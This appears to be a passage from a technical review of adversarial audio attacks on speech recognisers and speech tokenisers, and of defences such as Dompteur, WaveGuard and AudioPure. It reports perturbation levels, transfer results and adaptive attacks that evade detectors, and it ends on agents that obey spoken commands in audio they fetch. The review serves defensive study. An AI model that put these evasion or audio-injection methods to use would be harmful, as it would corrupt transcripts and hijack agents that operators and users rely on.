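An attacker who can't inspect the target has to search for a perturbation on a stand-in model. The damage to the target depends on the angle between the direction that most damages the stand-in and the direction that most damages the target. If the angle is close to 90 degrees, a larger perturbation helps little until it is loud enough to drown out the speech as any other noise would.

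The feature attack did less damage on models other than Whisper-small, which was used to make all its sounds. The word error rate was 75% on Whisper-small, but the same sounds caused error rates of 53% on Whisper-large, 42% on wav2vec 2.0 and 40% on HuBERT, another recogniser built on learned speech features. To do equal damage on those models, the attacker would have needed to change the features in a better direction or by a larger amount, and larger changes clearly lowered the quality scores.

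*TransferBreaker* studies an easier case for the attacker, where the stand-in is the public recogniser that an organisation has trained further for private use. The average word error rate was 136% on the public models and 92.6% on the privately trained copies, which was still high enough to make the transcripts useless. The copies remained vulnerable even after further training on as much as 1,000 hours of speech.

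The researchers analysed about four hours of altered Polish recordings. At the SNR limit of 27 dB, the perturbation has about one five-hundredth of the speech's energy. The average STOI was 0.97, so the words should remain clear. The average PESQ was 3.0, which they attribute mainly to a faint hiss in the pauses between words. No listeners took part, but an untouched recording has a PESQ of 4.5, so attentive people would probably hear a difference.

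An attacker may not need that hiss, though. The researchers also tried an attack called SAGO, which concentrates the perturbation on the parts of the recording with speech. SAGO caused slightly more errors than their own attack at the same SNR in all six comparisons against models they had hardened. Speech would mask more of such a perturbation, but they don't report how it sounded.

### Noise like a café's

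A speech tokeniser turns sound into units a language model can process. An encoder first converts each short stretch of sound into a list of numbers. In many systems, a quantiser then replaces the list with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook, and that entry's index is the token. A small change in the sound can move the list closer to a different entry, so the language model receives a different token.

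*Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* attacks this component without access to the target system. The attack alters speech to move its representations in three encoders, along with its MFCC features, away from those of the original. The researchers expect other systems to share the resulting weakness, and a test on 30 samples provides some evidence. They extracted the single direction that the encoders' gradients had most in common. A perturbation confined to that direction caused a word error rate of 155% on HuBERT, compared with 192% for the full attack and 26% for the perturbation left after removing the shared part.

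On one English collection, the attack raised the average word error rate of seven recognisers not used in the search from about 2.5% to 41%. Slightly stronger random noise raised it to only 3.6%. The two recognisers whose encoders were used in the search had error rates of 157% and 111% under the attack.

It also needed a strong perturbation, with SNRs between 16 and 18 dB. Relative to the speech, its noise had about ten times the power of *TransferBreaker*'s, as expected when the target is unfamiliar rather than a retrained copy of a public model. The languages, recognisers and search methods also differ, so transfer can explain only part of this 10 dB gap.

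The researchers aimed to keep the audio usable, with noise like a café's, which is a weaker goal than making the change inaudible. Twenty volunteers compared altered versions of four recordings with the originals. On a scale from 0 to 5, they rated the altered versions 3.01 for quality and 4.32 for how well the words matched. Ordinary café noise at this level would hardly affect a speech recogniser, so a listener would probably still trust the transcript.

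When the researchers relaxed the masking penalty beyond their chosen setting, the SNR kept falling but the error rates did not rise significantly, so more distortion would have helped the attacker little.

### Dompteur: letting attacks succeed audibly

Most defences try to stop attacks from working. *Dompteur*, from 2021, instead tries to make sure that people can hear them. Before the recogniser processes a recording, a program computes the masking threshold H at every moment and frequency and deletes any component whose level S satisfies

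S ≤ H + Φ

The defence removes sound below the hearing threshold, so a perturbation hidden there never reaches the network. It also removes everything below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz. The researchers trained the recogniser Kaldi on recordings filtered in this way, so it learned to do without the missing sound.

The margin Φ sets how much the program deletes. At zero, the program removes only sounds that the masking model predicts people can't hear. At 12 dB, it also removes faint sounds that people can hear.

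The researchers tested the defence against an attacker with full knowledge of it and no limit on perturbation size. The attacker had to turn 50 recordings into "send secret financial report". The table gives the best result for each recording from searches at four speeds. Segmental SNR covers successful attacks only, and a negative value means the noise was stronger than the speech.

| System | Successful attacks | Mean segmental SNR |
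|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Kaldi, attack ignores masking | 50 of 50 | 5.8 dB |
| Ordinary Kaldi, attack uses masking | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 0 dB | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 dB | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 9 dB | 27 of 50 | −7.1 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 12 dB | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 14 dB | 0 of 50 | – |

Removing only inaudible sound had a modest effect. Every attack still succeeded, but with about 5 dB more noise than the masked attack on ordinary Kaldi. Most of the protection came from deleting sound that people can hear, which raised the word error rate on normal speech from 5.9% for unmodified Kaldi to 7.8% at the largest margin.

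The paper's headline figure is that attackers had to add an average of 24.33 dB more noise. This is the difference between 8.7 dB and −15.6 dB, so it is based on the two attacks that succeeded at a margin of 12 dB. The result at 6 dB is more reliable because 46 attacks succeeded. They needed about 13 dB more noise than the masked attack on ordinary Kaldi.

The researchers ran an online MUSHRA test with 355 people, using speech, music and birdsong. Listeners rated the original, a masked attack on ordinary Kaldi, attacks on Dompteur with margins of 0, 6 and 12 dB, and a deliberately noisy anchor. The differences in rating were highly significant, and for speech, the version played accounted for about 82% of the variation in ratings. That figure somewhat overstates the defence's effect, because it includes the untouched original and the anchor, which people were bound to rate very differently.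 Still, noise stronger than the speech is hard to miss, and the researchers had chosen some of the cleanest successful attacks for the test.

### WaveGuard: comparing two transcripts

WaveGuard, which Hussain and colleagues also published in 2021, detects adversarial audio without a human listener. It transcribes a recording twice, once as received and once after a transformation that should leave normal speech intelligible, and flags the recording if the two transcripts differ too much. Adversarial transcripts tend to change because the transformation disturbs the perturbation.

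An attacker who knows that a defence transforms the audio can search for a sound that is transcribed as the target phrase both before and after the transformation. Hussain and colleagues ran such attacks on DeepSpeech. Simple transformations, such as rounding the samples or lowering the sampling rate and restoring it, failed against perturbations with average peaks between 92 and 342 units on the 16-bit scale.

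Two other transformations were much harder to beat. One reduces the sound to its energy in frequency bands spaced like those of the ear (a mel spectrogram) and rebuilds a waveform from that. The other, linear predictive coding (LPC), summarises each stretch of speech with a few coefficients that describe how the vocal tract shapes the sound. The results below give the detector's accuracy on clean and attacked recordings together, where guessing scores 50%.

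| Limit on any sample | Mean relative peak level, mel and LPC | Correct, mel | Correct, LPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | −29.4 dB for both | 95.5% | 86.0% |
| 1,000 | −23.5 dB for both | 84.0% | 72.5% |
| 4,000 | −15.1 dB and −16.7 dB | 50.0% | 50.0% |

With the perturbation's peak limited to 4,000, the attacks defeated both versions of the detector, using average peaks of 2,461 for the mel version and 2,167 for the LPC version. An attack on undefended DeepSpeech needed a peak of only 81, or −45.3 dB, so evading these detectors required about 30 dB more distortion. Hussain and colleagues inferred from the sizes that people would hear such perturbations, but did not run a listening test.

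### The same ideas on newer recognisers

Dompteur's results come from Kaldi and WaveGuard's adaptive tests from DeepSpeech, so their decibel figures apply to older recognisers. Two studies from 2026 used WaveGuard's transformations to clean recordings before newer recognisers transcribed them, then measured the remaining errors. Both also tested AudioPure, which adds noise to a recording and then removes it with a generative model trained on clean sound.

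| Attack and recogniser | Word error rate, no defence | WaveGuard's transformations | AudioPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient attack on Whisper-small | 61% | 15% | 8% |
| Feature attack on Whisper-small | 75% | 57% | 71% |
| Tokeniser attack on VibeVoice-ASR | 104% | 56% to 73% | 22% |

Cleaning a recording with AudioPure works well against the ordinary attack, whose perturbation is separate from the speech. It does little against the feature attack, perhaps because AudioPure makes a recording more like natural speech, which the altered recording already resembles.

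These results don't show that WaveGuard fails as a detector. If a transformation changes the transcript from one wrong version to another, the two transcripts still disagree, so WaveGuard should still flag the audio. Neither study measured how often that happens. The attackers also did not adapt to the defences, and one who did might do better than those in the table.

*TransferBreaker* includes a defence that trains the private recogniser on perturbed recordings. It reduced the average word error rate under attack from 92.6% to 27.8%, but raised the rate on clean speech from 16.4% to 18.9%. An attacker who copied the defence to build a better stand-in raised the error rate under attack to 43%, and one with the private model's weights raised it to between 54% and 61%. All these attacks kept to 27 dB, so the results don't show how much more distortion an attacker would need to bring the error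 rate back to 92.6%.

### When nobody is listening

A defence that makes attacks audible protects people only if somebody hears the sound, suspects it and can still intervene. Dompteur relies on this when it argues that an audible attack loses much of its malicious impact. The argument holds when an owner is sitting next to a voice assistant, but not when a program transcribes thousands of stored calls overnight or when agents fetch audio by themselves, as in Chen and colleagues' study.

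Larger perturbations might still help protect unattended systems, because a program could reject recordings that contain too much noise. But many genuine recordings are noisy too, and the noise from the tokeniser attack stays within the range of an ordinary street. Dompteur's stricter settings also protect unattended systems by cutting the number of successful attacks from 50 to 2. The benefit comes from that drop, since the noise in the remaining two makes no difference to a machine.

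Forcing an attacker to make the distortion audible does not by itself provide protection when no one is listening. In that case, the attacker may not need a perturbation. *Dompteur* acknowledges that anyone who controls the input can replace it with a plain spoken command. An agent that treats speech in a downloaded file as an instruction would obey that command.
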